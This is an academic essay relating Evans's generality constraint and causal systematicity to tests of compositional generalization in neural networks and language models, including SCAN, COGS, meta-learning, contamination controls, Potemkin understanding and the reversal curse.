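Evans worked on this problem in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), but about understanding language rather than about thought. He imagined a language with ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*. Each sentence joins one name with one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. Sentences containing *a* are about John, and those containing *b* are about Harry. *F* means "bald" and *G* means "happy".

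A theorist could describe what a speaker of this language understands with 100 axioms, one for each sentence, or with 20, one for each word. Both theories assign the same meanings to the same sentences, so they predict the same answers when someone asks the speaker what a sentence means. Evans wanted to know whether anything about the speaker could make one theory right and the other wrong.

His answer was that the axioms describe dispositions. If the 100-axiom theory is right, a person who understands the language has 100 of them, one for each sentence. One disposition leads her to judge, on hearing *Fa*, that the speaker means that John is bald. Another leads her to judge, on hearing *Ga*, that the speaker means that he is happy. If the 20-axiom theory is right, she has one disposition for each word, and they work in pairs. Her disposition for *a* leads her, on hearing *a* with any predicate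 she understands, to judge that the speaker means that John has the property the predicate stands for. Her disposition for *F* leads her, on hearing *F* with any name she understands, to judge that the speaker means that the person named is bald. When she hears *Fa*, the two dispositions together produce the single judgement that the speaker means that John is bald.

Evans treated a disposition as a real state with causes and effects. To have the disposition for *a*, a speaker needs a single state that helps to explain her responses to all ten sentences containing *a*. A speaker with the 100 dispositions therefore doesn't automatically have the 20, even though the behaviour is the same. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, contrasts this approach with the idea that speakers implicitly believe the axioms. On Evans's approach, the right form for a theory of meaning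 depends partly on the internal workings of the language's speakers.

It also means that evidence can decide between the theories. A sentence speaker has 100 separate dispositions, while a word speaker has 20 shared ones. Evans suggested looking at how people learn a language and how they lose it. If a word speaker is taught ten sentences in which each name and each predicate appears once, and she can work out what each word contributes, she will understand the other 90. A sentence speaker would have to learn all 100.

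The same pattern holds when a speaker loses understanding. If a stroke destroys a word speaker's disposition for *a*, she stops understanding exactly the ten sentences that contain it. A sentence speaker could lose the same ten, but if she lost ten sentences at random, the chance that they would be all the sentences containing some one word is about 1 in 870 billion. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten sentences from 100, and only 20 of them meet that condition.

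Davies added evidence from how speakers revise their understanding. Suppose a speaker learns that *a* refers to John's brother. A word speaker who revises her understanding of one sentence containing *a* will also revise the other nine, whereas a sentence speaker could revise only one.

Davies generalised the idea under the name causal systematicity. A process is causally systematic with respect to a pattern in its responses if the same mechanism explains every response that fits the pattern. One such pattern is that all inputs with *a* produce judgements about John. A drinks machine that sells black tea, white tea, black coffee and white coffee could have one milk valve that opens for both white drinks, or separate supplies of ready-mixed white tea and white coffee. Customers get the same drinks either way, unless the shared valve jams and both white drinks come out black. Only the machine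 with the shared valve is causally systematic with respect to milk.

Davies also asked, in 1987, whether a difference of a single axiom could correspond to something real. Twenty axioms are enough for Evans's language if each predicate's axiom also specifies how to combine the predicate with a name. A theorist could instead put the method of combination in its own axiom, which makes 21. The extra axiom could correspond to something real if speakers had a separate state for combining names with predicates. A speaker who lost that state would lose all 100 sentences at once but might still recognise each word.

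The argument can lead back to a language of thought. If one mechanism responds to every input about John, those inputs must share some physical property that triggers it, and that property looks a lot like a symbol. *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* argues for mental sentences from our ordinary ideas of thoughts, concepts and inference, and finds a tension between those ideas and connectionism. It also considers the possible eliminativist consequence that, if our brains turned out to be networks without such sentences, we might not be thinkers in the ordinary sense.

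Van Gelder's distinction makes that consequence less pressing, because the shared property could belong to the whole state, as divisibility by 9 does. But it is still unclear what counts as "the same mechanism" in a network. In many networks, every weight contributes to every response. If we treat such a network as a single mechanism, causal systematicity becomes trivial. If we say instead that each input uses the weights in its own way, every such network falls into the same class as a lookup table. To apply Davies's idea, a researcher has to find some intermediate piece, such as a direction in the activations, that makes the same contribution to many responses and that she can change by itself.

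### The same changes in a network

Researchers can produce all three of Davies's and Evans's patterns in a network, often more precisely than in a person. The table gives the predictions for the imaginary speakers and a corresponding test.

| Change | Sentence speaker | Word speaker | Test on a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a new name from one sentence | Understands that sentence | Understands the name with all ten predicates | Train it further on one sentence with a new name, then try the name with other predicates |
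| Losing one disposition | Loses one sentence | Loses the ten sentences that contain the word | Remove a component, or replace its activity with its activity on another input |
| Revising what a name refers to | Changes one sentence at a time | Changes all ten together | Edit one of its facts and check what else changes |

Further training corresponds to acquisition, but a good result has more than one explanation. McDermott's imagined rules for compiling a mind into a table suggest an alternative. A learner could use shared states to work out the meanings of all 100 sentences, store the answers separately, and then lose the shared states. She would then be a sentence speaker, even though she had learned the way a word speaker does. This would be odd in a person, but a network's organisation can change a great deal during training, so evidence about how it learned something doesn't settle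 how it works now.

Removing components avoids that problem because it tests the finished network. But it can mislead if separate records happen to sit close together. If a library keeps its 100 sentences on cards in alphabetical order of name, a fire on one shelf can destroy every card about John, though the cards share nothing but their location. The calculation of 1 in 870 billion assumed random losses, but a fire destroys neighboring cards together. Removing a shared component can also seem to have no effect if another component takes over its work.

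Swapping a model's internal activity is often more informative than disrupting it. If a researcher replaces the activity for Sally with the activity for Mary, the answers should change to the ones that are right for Mary, not just get worse. Damage alone could not produce this change, which requires the activity for Mary to keep its function in a new place.

An edit tests something slightly different from Davies's revision, in which a speaker learns that *a* refers to someone else and should change her understanding of every sentence containing *a*. If she learns instead that Sally is short, not tall, she should change her mind about whether Sally can reach the top shelf, but not about whether Sally is bald. A good edit likewise changes what follows from the edited fact and leaves unrelated facts alone. An edit that changed everything the model could output about Sally would suggest that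 the editing was clumsy or that the network doesn't store its facts about her separately.

Even well-placed consequences don't show that the structure is conceptual, because Heck's cognitive maps have them too. If someone discovers that the museum is not where she thought, she moves its marker on her mental map, and its position relative to the harbour, the station and everything else nearby changes at once. Heck thinks this is a rational change in how she represents the city. But it isn't like replacing one sentence in a description, because the map doesn't break down into a unique list of sentences. A language model could handle some subjects in the same map-like way, and update its answers about distances perfectly without having a separate state for each relation.

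Training and editing change a network's weights, while a swap normally changes only its activations on one input. To credit a model with a lasting ability to think of Sally, one would want to find something in its weights that produces a suitable state whenever she comes up, and evidence that the model uses that state.

### Which combinations a thinker must manage

In the language of 100 sentences, every name combines sensibly with every predicate. In ordinary thought, some combinations don't make sense. Under Evans's proviso about categories, a thinker can meet the constraint without being able to make sense of "Julius Caesar is a prime number".

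Elisabeth Camp argued in 2004 for dropping the proviso. She points out that such sentences have consequences. If Caesar is a prime number, then a prime number crossed the Rubicon, and if he is also greater than 2, he is odd. People rely on such consequences to understand metaphors. To understand Macbeth's line that life is "but a walking shadow", a listener has to work out what would follow if life were one, then pick out the consequences that fit. Camp sees no good reason to deny that sentences with such consequences can be true or false, and concludes that a competent thinker ought to be able to grasp them.

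The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* observes that sentences like "Caesar is a prime number" are odd in their own way, since they don't seem simply false, like "2 + 2 = 5", or ungrammatical, like "The ran this". Philosophers have variously attributed the oddness to syntax, to meaning, and to how people use sentences. Which explanation is right affects what the constraint requires. If "Caesar is a prime number" means nothing, it expresses no thought, so the constraint doesn't require anyone to be able to think it. If it has a clear meaning but people almost never have reason to say it, someone who can't think it has a gap in her abilities.

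It seems wise to begin testing a language model with combinations that both sides accept. A model that does badly with "Caesar is a prime number" may have a gap in what it can combine, or it may be responding to a sentence that many people also find senseless. Success would be weak evidence too, because philosophers have used this example since the 1930s and the model may well have learned what they usually write about it. "Sally is left-handed" avoids both problems if the training text doesn't contain it.

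Peter Carruthers, who writes about animal minds, thinks the constraint is too strong even within a category. He proposes that if a creature can think that *a* is *F*, there must be some other properties it could think *a* has, and some other things it could think are *F*. A honeybee might meet this condition. Bees dance to communicate the direction and distance of food, water and possible nest sites, so they can combine one location with several kinds of thing and one kind of thing with several locations. But they may be unable to combine either with most of the other information they have.

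Simple minds can satisfy Carruthers's version, but a network would satisfy it too easily. A network that had stored 9,990 of 10,000 sentences separately, and could recombine the parts of the other ten, might pass. *The Generality of Particular Thought* takes an intermediate position, requiring "some reasonable range" of properties and objects. The phrase is vague, but an experimenter can make it precise by stating in advance which names and predicates she will test and reporting the share of pairs the model handles.

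Beck's work on animals' approximate sense of number shows that failures to recombine also matter. Psychologists call the mental states involved analog magnitudes because they grow with the number they represent, much as the liquid in a thermometer rises with the temperature. An animal can compare two of them only if the ratio between the numbers is large enough. If a pigeon needs a ratio of at least 1.3, it can represent 20 pecks as fewer than 30 and 22 pecks as fewer than 33, since both ratios are 1.5. So it can represent all four numbers, and it can represent one number as smaller than another. But it can't represent 20 as fewer than 22, or 30 as fewer than 33, because those ratios are only 1.1.

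The pigeon's limit comes from how these states represent numbers, so the pigeon has it even when nothing is impairing its thinking. We therefore can't excuse it as we would excuse a thinker who has had a blow to the head. For this reason, Beck treats whether a state has conceptual content as largely an empirical question about the structure of the underlying neural representations.

Failures in a language model could follow a similar rule. If a model can't tell whether Sally is taller than Mary when their heights differ by less than a centimetre, it may have a coarse representation of height but a good way of combining it with people. If it fails for half of all pairs with no pattern, it more likely stored the pairs it gets right one at a time. The overall score isn't enough to distinguish these failures, since both models could score the same.

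### A working definition

These arguments allow a more exact definition of representational recombination, which researchers could apply to a network. A model recombines representations, over a stated range of things and properties, if it meets five conditions:

1. For each thing *a*, it has a common state that occurs when it processes claims about *a*, whichever property they attribute to it.
2. For each property *F*, it has a common state that occurs when it processes claims that something is *F*, whichever thing they are about.
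3. The same operation combines these states for every pair, and keeps track of which thing has which property.
4. The combination has the right downstream effects. It leads to correct answers about what follows, and those answers change in the right way if one of the states changes.
5. All of this extends to pairs that were not in the training text.

In symbols, let *s*(*a*) and *s*(*F*) be the common states, *C* the operation that combines them, and *q* a question about the result. The model's answer is then

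answer = *g*(*C*(*s*(*a*), *s*(*F*)), *q*)

where *g* stands for all the later processing. The important point is that *C* and *g* stay the same for every pair. For Evans's language, the model needs 20 states and one way of combining them. A sentence-by-sentence system has no use for *C*, because it goes straight from each of the 100 sentences to its own stored state.

The definition allows both the language of thought and van Gelder's alternative, because *C* could place the two states side by side or produce a single vector in which neither has a place of its own. A "common state" also does not have to be exactly the same numbers each time. The activations for Sally will probably differ a little between a school report and a joke. It would be reasonable to treat them as the same state if exchanging one for the other does not change the model's answers, which researchers can test by intervening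 on the activations.

Each of the five conditions rules out some systems. The three-line template program fails the condition about downstream effects, although it handles any new word added to its lists. Block's conversation machine gives the right answers about what follows but has no common state for Sally. The transformer learning division would have failed the condition about new pairs for much of its training.

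If Evans was right, meeting the definition is probably necessary for conceptual thought. He held that a single state must help to explain all of a person's thoughts about Sally, and a model with no common state for her would not meet that requirement. A use theorist would disagree, since she asks only for the right responses. Someone who accepts Evans's view could also be unsure about the exact conditions, because a person might have one state for Sally's face and another for her name, and still think of one woman by coordinating the two.

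There is more agreement that the definition is not sufficient. Clapp and Duhau describe the generality constraint itself as a necessary condition for conceptual thought, and even a simple database, which hardly anyone would say is thinking, could come very close to meeting the five conditions. Suppose a school stores one record number for Sally and one code for being short. The software links any record to any code in the same way, including pairs nobody has entered before. If a secretary records that Sally is short, Sally appears on the list of pupils who need a lower desk. If the secretary changes the record number to Mary's, Mary appears on the list instead.

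The database has no Idea of Sally in Evans's sense, because it has no grasp of what makes her one particular girl and not another. Its record number picks her out only because people at the school use it that way. Peacocke's account would also require the database to know what it is for someone to be Sally or to be short. Whether a language model could have such knowledge depends on what connects its states to the world, and the five conditions don't settle that.

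Evans also thought that shared states could exist without being beliefs. A rat that has been ill after eating a food will avoid it. A person who believes that the food is poisonous can also warn her family or feed it to an enemy. Her belief can serve many purposes, depending on what else she believes and wants, while the rat's state leads only to avoidance. Evans denied that a speaker's tacit knowledge of what *a* and *F* mean was a belief, because it serves only to produce and understand speech. So even a word speaker's 20 shared dispositions would not be concepts. A language model might likewise have a shared state for Sally that it uses to complete sentences about her height but never to plan a seating chart.

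A thinker may also have to make her thoughts consistent with one another. *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) distinguishes four senses in which people have called thought systematic. It argues that networks are compatible in principle with the kind that concerned Fodor and Pylyshyn, but that forming a consistent and coherent body of thought remains a "hard" challenge. A model could correctly combine its state for Sally with every property it can represent, and still write that she is the tallest girl in her class in one conversation and the shortest in the next.

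## Testing combinations the model was not trained on

One of the five conditions for representational recombination is that it extends to pairs absent from the training text. Researchers can test this without looking inside a model. They keep a combination out of training, ask the trained model a question whose answer depends on what the combination means, and work out which internal organisation would best explain its answers. The mistakes can be as useful as the score, because different methods of answering without recombination lead to different mistakes.

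Suppose a model is trained on two-person stories such as "Sally is tall and Mary is short. Who can reach the top shelf?" With four names, there are 12 ways to choose who is tall and who is short. A researcher leaves out the three stories in which Sally is short and trains the model on the other nine. The training stories still include Sally and short people, but Sally is never short in them. The researcher then gives the model "Mary is tall and Sally is short" and asks who can reach the shelf.

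A model could memorise the nine training stories and rely on word counts for anything new. It would then answer "Sally", because "Sally" was the right answer in all three of her training stories and "Mary" in only two of her five. A model that combines a representation of Sally with a representation of being short would answer "Mary". Both models get all nine training stories right, but the one using word counts does worse than guessing on the three held-out stories, missing all of them, while the one that combines representations gets them all right.

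A correct answer rules out word counts as the explanation, but not every shortcut. A model could also answer "Mary" by picking whichever name came just before "is tall", ignoring Sally altogether. The researcher could reword the story as "Sally, unlike Mary, is short", or ask who needs a stool. If the model still answers correctly, any shortcut that explains its answers has to be more complicated, and after enough of these changes recombination becomes the simpler explanation.

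### Jumping twice

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands for running tests like this. Each command is in simplified English and has one correct sequence of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes a left turn followed by a jump. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were the standard choice for language before transformers. They then tested the networks on four kinds of new command.

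| Test | What the training set left out | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Length | Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | Every longer command containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | Every longer command containing "jump" | 1.2% |

The random test shows that the networks weren't just repeating memorised answers, since they had never seen those exact commands. But they had seen most of the parts in training, which would include many commands with each half of "jump right after walk around left". The "jump" test is closer to Evans's constraint. The networks trained on "jump" by itself thousands of times, and they learned "run twice", "walk twice" and "look twice", but they almost never got "jump twice" right.

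Lake and Baroni admitted that this might be too much to ask, because nothing in the training set showed that jumping was the same sort of action as walking. *Jump to better conclusions*, a 2018 reply, went further and argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization at all. Lake and Baroni had also tried an easier version of the test in their original paper, adding some longer commands with "jump" to the training set. With eight of these commands, the best network got 38.3% of the remaining "jump" commands right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The word speaker in Evans's language of 100 sentences needs only one sentence to learn what a new name contributes to all the others. The networks, by contrast, improved gradually, as one would expect if they were learning one group of cases after another.

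The "turn left" score is much higher, but the errors suggest that the network reached it in an odd way. In the run that Lake and Baroni examined, the network made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". A person who understood the first command would almost certainly understand the second. Convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, later did better on SCAN, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their errors were also unsystematic, which suggests that they hadn't fully mastered any of the rules.

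*What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which artificial agents invented a code in order to cooperate. The agents handled new combinations even though the parts of their messages had no stable, reusable meanings. These messages are not the agents' internal states, so the experiments are only a parallel. Still, the results make it risky to infer from a model's success on new combinations that its internal code has stable, reusable parts.

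### A hedgehog in a new place

SCAN's commands are a very small part of English. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses a wider range of sentences and tests whether networks can translate each one into a logical form that states who did what to whom. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the network has to mark the hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten. The 24,155 training examples contain systematic gaps. For instance, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training, and the test includes sentences like "The baby liked the hedgehog". The test covers 21 kinds of gap, with 1,000 sentences for each.

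Kim and Linzen trained a small transformer and two recurrent networks from scratch. All three scored at least 96% on new sentences of familiar kinds. On sentences that fell into the gaps in the training data, the transformer averaged 35% and the recurrent networks 32% and 16%. Scores on these sentences also varied a lot between runs of the same network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples, even though the runs scored almost the same on ordinary sentences. Similarly, the two networks that draw the same skull behave differently only under unusual conditions.

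Kim and Linzen distinguished two kinds of generalization. Lexical generalization means handling a familiar word in a familiar position where that word hasn't appeared before, as with the hedgehog. Structural generalization means handling a familiar type of phrase in a new position. In training, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appeared only as objects ("Noah ate the cake on the plate"), and the test used them as subjects ("The cake on the table burned"). The networks sometimes got the lexical cases right but got almost none of the structural ones right.

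Evans's constraint is mostly about lexical generalization, since it requires a thinker to combine a thing and a property that she can already think about. It doesn't obviously require her to handle longer or more deeply nested thoughts than she has had before. A network that failed only at structural generalization could therefore meet the constraint for simple thoughts, though it would be a much more limited thinker than a person.

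COGS also has a weakness as a test of meaning, because it counts an output as correct only if it exactly matches the expected logical form. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of that format strongly affect scores. A network may correctly represent who ate what and still be marked wrong because its output doesn't follow the expected format.

### Training a network to recombine

Six years after SCAN, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, showed that a small standard transformer could do much better if it was trained by practicing recombination. They gave it 100,000 short episodes, each with its own invented language. In one episode, "dax" might mean a red circle and "lug" a blue one, while "kiki" reverses the order of whatever is on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue, then red. In the next episode, the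 same words mean something else. In each episode, the network gets some examples and has to work out what new instructions mean.

Because the meanings keep changing, storing the meaning of "dax kiki lug" in its weights would not help the network. It has to get the meaning of each word from the examples and then apply a procedure that works for any words. Its success is therefore better explained by a general operation for combining meanings than by a table of combinations.

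Lake and Baroni gave the same type of task to 25 adults, who answered correctly only 80.7% of the time, even though the recombination was simple and they could still see the examples. The network was correct 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled its answers at random, and always correct when they took its most probable answer. The 82.4% is close to the human score partly because Lake and Baroni mixed human-like mistakes into the network's training at about the rate people made them.

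The researchers then adapted the method to SCAN and COGS by shuffling the meanings of words during training. On SCAN's "jump" test, the error rate fell from 99.27% for an ordinary transformer to 0.22%. On the lexical part of COGS, it fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. The ordinary transformer therefore got about 94% of the lexical cases right, far more than Kim and Linzen's transformer, which had a different set-up. Theirs averaged 35% overall and scored close to zero on the three structural cases, which implies that it got only about 41% of the lexical cases right. Much of the original failure was therefore due to the set-up rather than to a limit on what transformers can do.

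The new method did not help with longer outputs or new sentence structures, where the error rate was still 100%. Lake and Baroni also say that the network doesn't automatically handle forms of generalization it hasn't practised. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that they wanted to know why minds have to be systematic, and that this network is systematic only because somebody trained it to be. That reply is fair as a point about explanation, but it matters less for Evans's constraint, which concerns what a thinker can do, not how she became able to do it.

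### More variety in the training data

Large language models learn from a far wider range of text than SCAN or COGS offers, and this alone seems to help. In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) took models already trained to predict text and trained them further on the two benchmarks. They did significantly better than models trained on the benchmarks alone, even when the earlier text was entirely in languages other than English or was computer code. The models therefore can't have simply remembered English sentences. Earlier training on protein sequences mostly made the results worse.

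Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, propose an explanation for the gap between lexical and structural cases. COGS contains many different nouns but very few kinds of noun phrase, and most follow either the pattern of "a cat" and "the mice" or that of "a cat on a mat". They added natural variety to COGS, such as adjectives and plurals, and made over a hundred versions of SCAN with more or less variety. Greater variety was associated with better generalization, equally strongly for words and for structures. This may be because a network that has seen only two kinds of noun phrase can treat each as a special case, but with ten kinds it does better by learning what they have in common.

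Work on images has found similar results. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that vision models' accuracy dropped by between 27% and 95% on combinations of familiar features that were absent from training. Training on a wider range of combinations helped, but adding more pictures of the same combinations was not enough to fix the problem.

Researchers still disagree about whether the early tests were fair to the networks. Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a fair training set must show each operation applied to each kind of input. By this standard, testing a network on "The cake on the table burned" is unfair if its training data never included a phrase like "the cake on the table" as a subject. Moisio and colleagues think the standard is too strict. Kim and Linzen had already pointed out that children probably don't hear modified phrases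 in every possible position either, yet they learn a general rule. If a fair test required training examples of everything a learner has to do, passing it would be little evidence that the learner can go beyond those examples.

Moisio and colleagues also note that pretrained models correctly handle sentences whose subject is a phrase like "the cake on the table". This is weak evidence that the models can generalize to new structures, because their pretraining text already contains many sentences with similar subjects, such as "the man in the corner".

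### Models that have read almost everything

This problem affects nearly every held-out test of a large language model. "Sally is short" will be somewhere in the training text, and so will "The baby liked the hedgehog" or something very similar. Companies rarely publish all of their training text, so outsiders usually can't check. Even a search that found no exact match would not be enough, because for Evans's purposes the thought has to be new, not just the sentence. A story about a girl named Sally who couldn't reach the biscuits would also put Sally and shortness together.

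Researchers can use invented words to test combinations that a model did not see in training. A model can't have read that a "bafowa" is short if nobody has ever written about one. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) describes an experiment that replaced the critical words in tests of recombination with words the models had not encountered. The pretrained models' scores dropped drastically, while the scores of models without pretraining did not. This suggests that the earlier scores came partly from what the pretrained models had read about the original words.

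Part of the drop could also come from the strangeness of the words. A tokenizer may split "bafowa" into three or four meaningless pieces, and the model may have trouble treating them as a unit in any position. To separate the two causes, researchers can test the invented word both in the position where the model learned it and in a new one. The problem is the word if the model does equally badly in both positions, and recombination if it does badly only in the new one.

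*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes a larger test of recent models, using tasks built from the rules of invented languages. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 representative strings from their questions and answers. They also used a program that predicts the next word only from how often word sequences occur in those collections. It predicted the right continuation for only one of 12 versions of the questions, and for none when they took word order into account. The researchers acknowledge that these checks can't prove a model never met the rules, but conclude that direct recall is an implausible explanation for any model's success. The checks don't show how the models reached their correct answers.

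A more thorough solution is to control the text a model is trained on. The thesis *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) uses filtered corpus training. Researchers use a program to delete every sentence of a certain kind from a large body of ordinary text, then train one model on the filtered text and an otherwise identical one on all of it. In one case, they deleted every sentence with a subject like "the cake on the table", which creates the same gap as in COGS but in natural English. If the two models do equally well on such sentences, the model trained on the filtered text must have learned to handle them from other sentences. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) applies the method to an unusual English construction, as in "a beautiful five days", and reports that models can learn it from related constructions that are more common.

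A filter can miss things. *LittleLearner* (2026) describes a training set limited to what American children learn up to about age eleven. Its makers scanned the finished text for 126 phrases from more advanced lessons and found them in 0.09% of the passages, but the scan could not detect advanced material that contained none of those phrases.

The main drawback of controlled training is that training a new model for each question is expensive, so the models are much smaller than the ones people use. If a small model recombines after filtering, that shows learning from text can produce this ability. It doesn't show whether a particular large model has the ability, or over what range of things and properties.

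### Defining a haiku and recognising one

Another way to check whether a model has separate pieces where it should have a shared one is to test it on the same concept in different tasks. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then failed to produce a rhyme when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly judged that its words did not rhyme.

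Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few exam questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a good question will expose this. They use the term keystone for a set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if she understands the concept. A model has Potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still gets the concept wrong elsewhere. If models can do this, an exam designed for people may not be a valid test for models.

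Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, the researchers asked it to classify examples, generate new ones and edit existing ones. The error rates, which they called "potemkin rates", were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The researchers doubled the classification rate so that random guessing would score 1, which means the models classified about 27% of the examples wrongly.

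The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* criticises the study for having no human comparison group, since students often memorise definitions they can't apply. It also objects that the examples of psychological bias came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The post argues that the doubling inflates the results, so it halves all three rates. But according to the paper's note on these results, only the classification rate was doubled, so the 40% error rates for generating and editing examples seem not to need halving. The post accepts that the results are at least some evidence that the models generalise badly.

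A model that wrongly classifies a poem as a haiku has still, in some sense, applied the concept of a haiku to it. Evans's generality constraint requires only that a thinker be able to entertain a thought, and people often entertain false ones. In a second, more relevant experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate conversation whether it was an example. Across nine models, the answers conflicted in about 11% of cases (0.22 after doubling). One would expect fewer conflicts if a single state were responsible for everything a model did with the concept. But the rate ranged from about 32% for GPT-4o to under 2% for o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before answering.

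They also had models write new questions about a concept, answer them and grade the answers. The rate of disagreement, after doubling, was 0.62, which they call a lower bound on misunderstanding. They argue that if a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong, and either mistake reveals a misunderstanding. That doesn't follow, because a model could understand a concept and still make a mistake in applying it. In one of their examples, about family relationships, someone could understand what a second cousin is but lose count of the generations. Their formal definition has the same problem. It requires a correct verdict on every relevant example, so a poet who miscounted a syllable once would fail it.

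These models are all old now, but related problems have appeared since. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports on models that had to spot false definitions of technical terms. In 78 cases, both models that reason in writing accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model had rejected. In their written reasoning, they sometimes filled in what was missing from the definition. In other cases they identified the problem but dismissed it, so the information didn't affect their answer.

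### Right once and right every time

Linguists distinguish between having an ability and using it successfully. Noam Chomsky called a speaker's knowledge of her language her competence, and what she does with it on a particular occasion her performance, which also depends on memory, attention and luck. The generality constraint concerns competence, so Evans could allow for occasional failures, but a held-out test measures only performance.

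*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compares how often current models can answer a question with how consistently they do so. The researchers tested 18 models several times on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try and reached 100% when allowed repeated attempts. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated attempts and variants, the average fell to 85.8%.

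Some of this gap is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885). The perfect score for repeated attempts suggests that the best models rarely lacked the ability altogether, although repeated attempts also give a model more chances to guess. Four random guesses on a yes-or-no question include the right answer 94% of the time. The questions also aren't a fair sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from ones that at least one of five models had already got wrong.

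Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Several models, for example, failed to count the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. They may not have picked out the steam, in which case the error isn't evidence about whether they can combine the idea of a mug with the idea of steam. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text, which fits this explanation, because thinking for longer doesn't help a model detect steam it missed. The failures on text are more relevant to the generality constraint, and there were far fewer of them.

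Lacking a shared representation is only one possible reason a model fails on a new combination. In a 2025 theoretical paper, Lippl and Stachenfeld point out that structured representations help with new combinations, but that it is unclear when they are enough. Moisio and colleagues cite several studies in which networks had compositional representations but did not behave compositionally. The same doubt applies to the reversal curse, in which models trained on "A is B" fail to answer questions that start from B.

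Removing one source of difficulty can sometimes show why a model fails. In SCAN's length test, Lake and Baroni prevented the networks from stopping before they had produced the right number of actions. The best network's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so its only error on many commands had been stopping at the wrong point.

The "jump" failure had a different cause, which Lake and Baroni found by comparing the vectors a network produced for different commands. On a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, "run" scored 0.73 with "look" and 0.65 with "walk". The closest command to "jump" scored only 0.15. The network had not learned to represent jumping as an action like the others, so what it had learned about doing things twice did not carry over to jumping. More recently, *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) used the geometry of such vectors to predict which new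 SCAN commands a network would get wrong. Its predictions were significantly better than chance, though it made them without looking at the particular command.

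## Teaching a model one new fact and seeing what follows

Keeping a combination out of a large model's training text is hard, but a researcher can easily teach a trained model one invented fact and then ask questions whose answers depend on both that fact and what the model learned earlier. If the model stores the fact using shared representations of its parts, as the word speaker does in Evans's language of 100 sentences, training on a single sentence should change many answers.

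Suppose the fact is that Tamsin Orrell, an invented person, is the only lighthouse keeper in Iceland. The researcher trains the model on a few wordings of this fact, and later on a correction saying that Orrell works in Portugal, not Iceland.

| Question | Answer after the first fact | Answer after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Tamsin Orrell keep a lighthouse? | Iceland | Portugal |
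| Who is Iceland's only lighthouse keeper? | Tamsin Orrell | Not Tamsin Orrell |
| What is the capital of the country where she works? | Reykjavik | Lisbon |
| Which currency does she probably earn? | Icelandic króna | Euro |
| Does she work near the sea? | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| What is the capital of Iceland? | Reykjavik | Reykjavik |

The model only has to repeat what it read to say where Orrell keeps a lighthouse. The question about Iceland's only lighthouse keeper uses the same fact in the opposite direction, and the questions about her country's capital and currency combine it with something the model already knew. The last two answers should stay the same after the correction, because Orrell still works in a lighthouse and Iceland's capital hasn't changed. After learning one sentence about Orrell, a model that knows fifty facts about Iceland should be able to answer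 fifty new questions about the country where she works.

### Facts that work in one direction

The models of 2023 failed at questions like "Who is Iceland's only lighthouse keeper?" even when they had just learned who she was. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) taught GPT-3 made-up facts about invented celebrities. Some sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others put the description first, such as one that identified the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" as Uriah Hawthorne. The model saw each of these facts in 30 wordings, but always in the same order. To hint that facts can appear in either order, the researchers also included other celebrities whose facts the model saw in both.

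When a question followed the order of training, GPT-3 gave the exact answer for 96.7% of the description-first facts and 50.0% of the name-first facts. Names are easier to match exactly than long descriptions. In the opposite order, it scored 0.1% and 0.0%, and it gave the right name no more probability than a random name from the same data. The researchers got the same result with a larger dataset and with other models.

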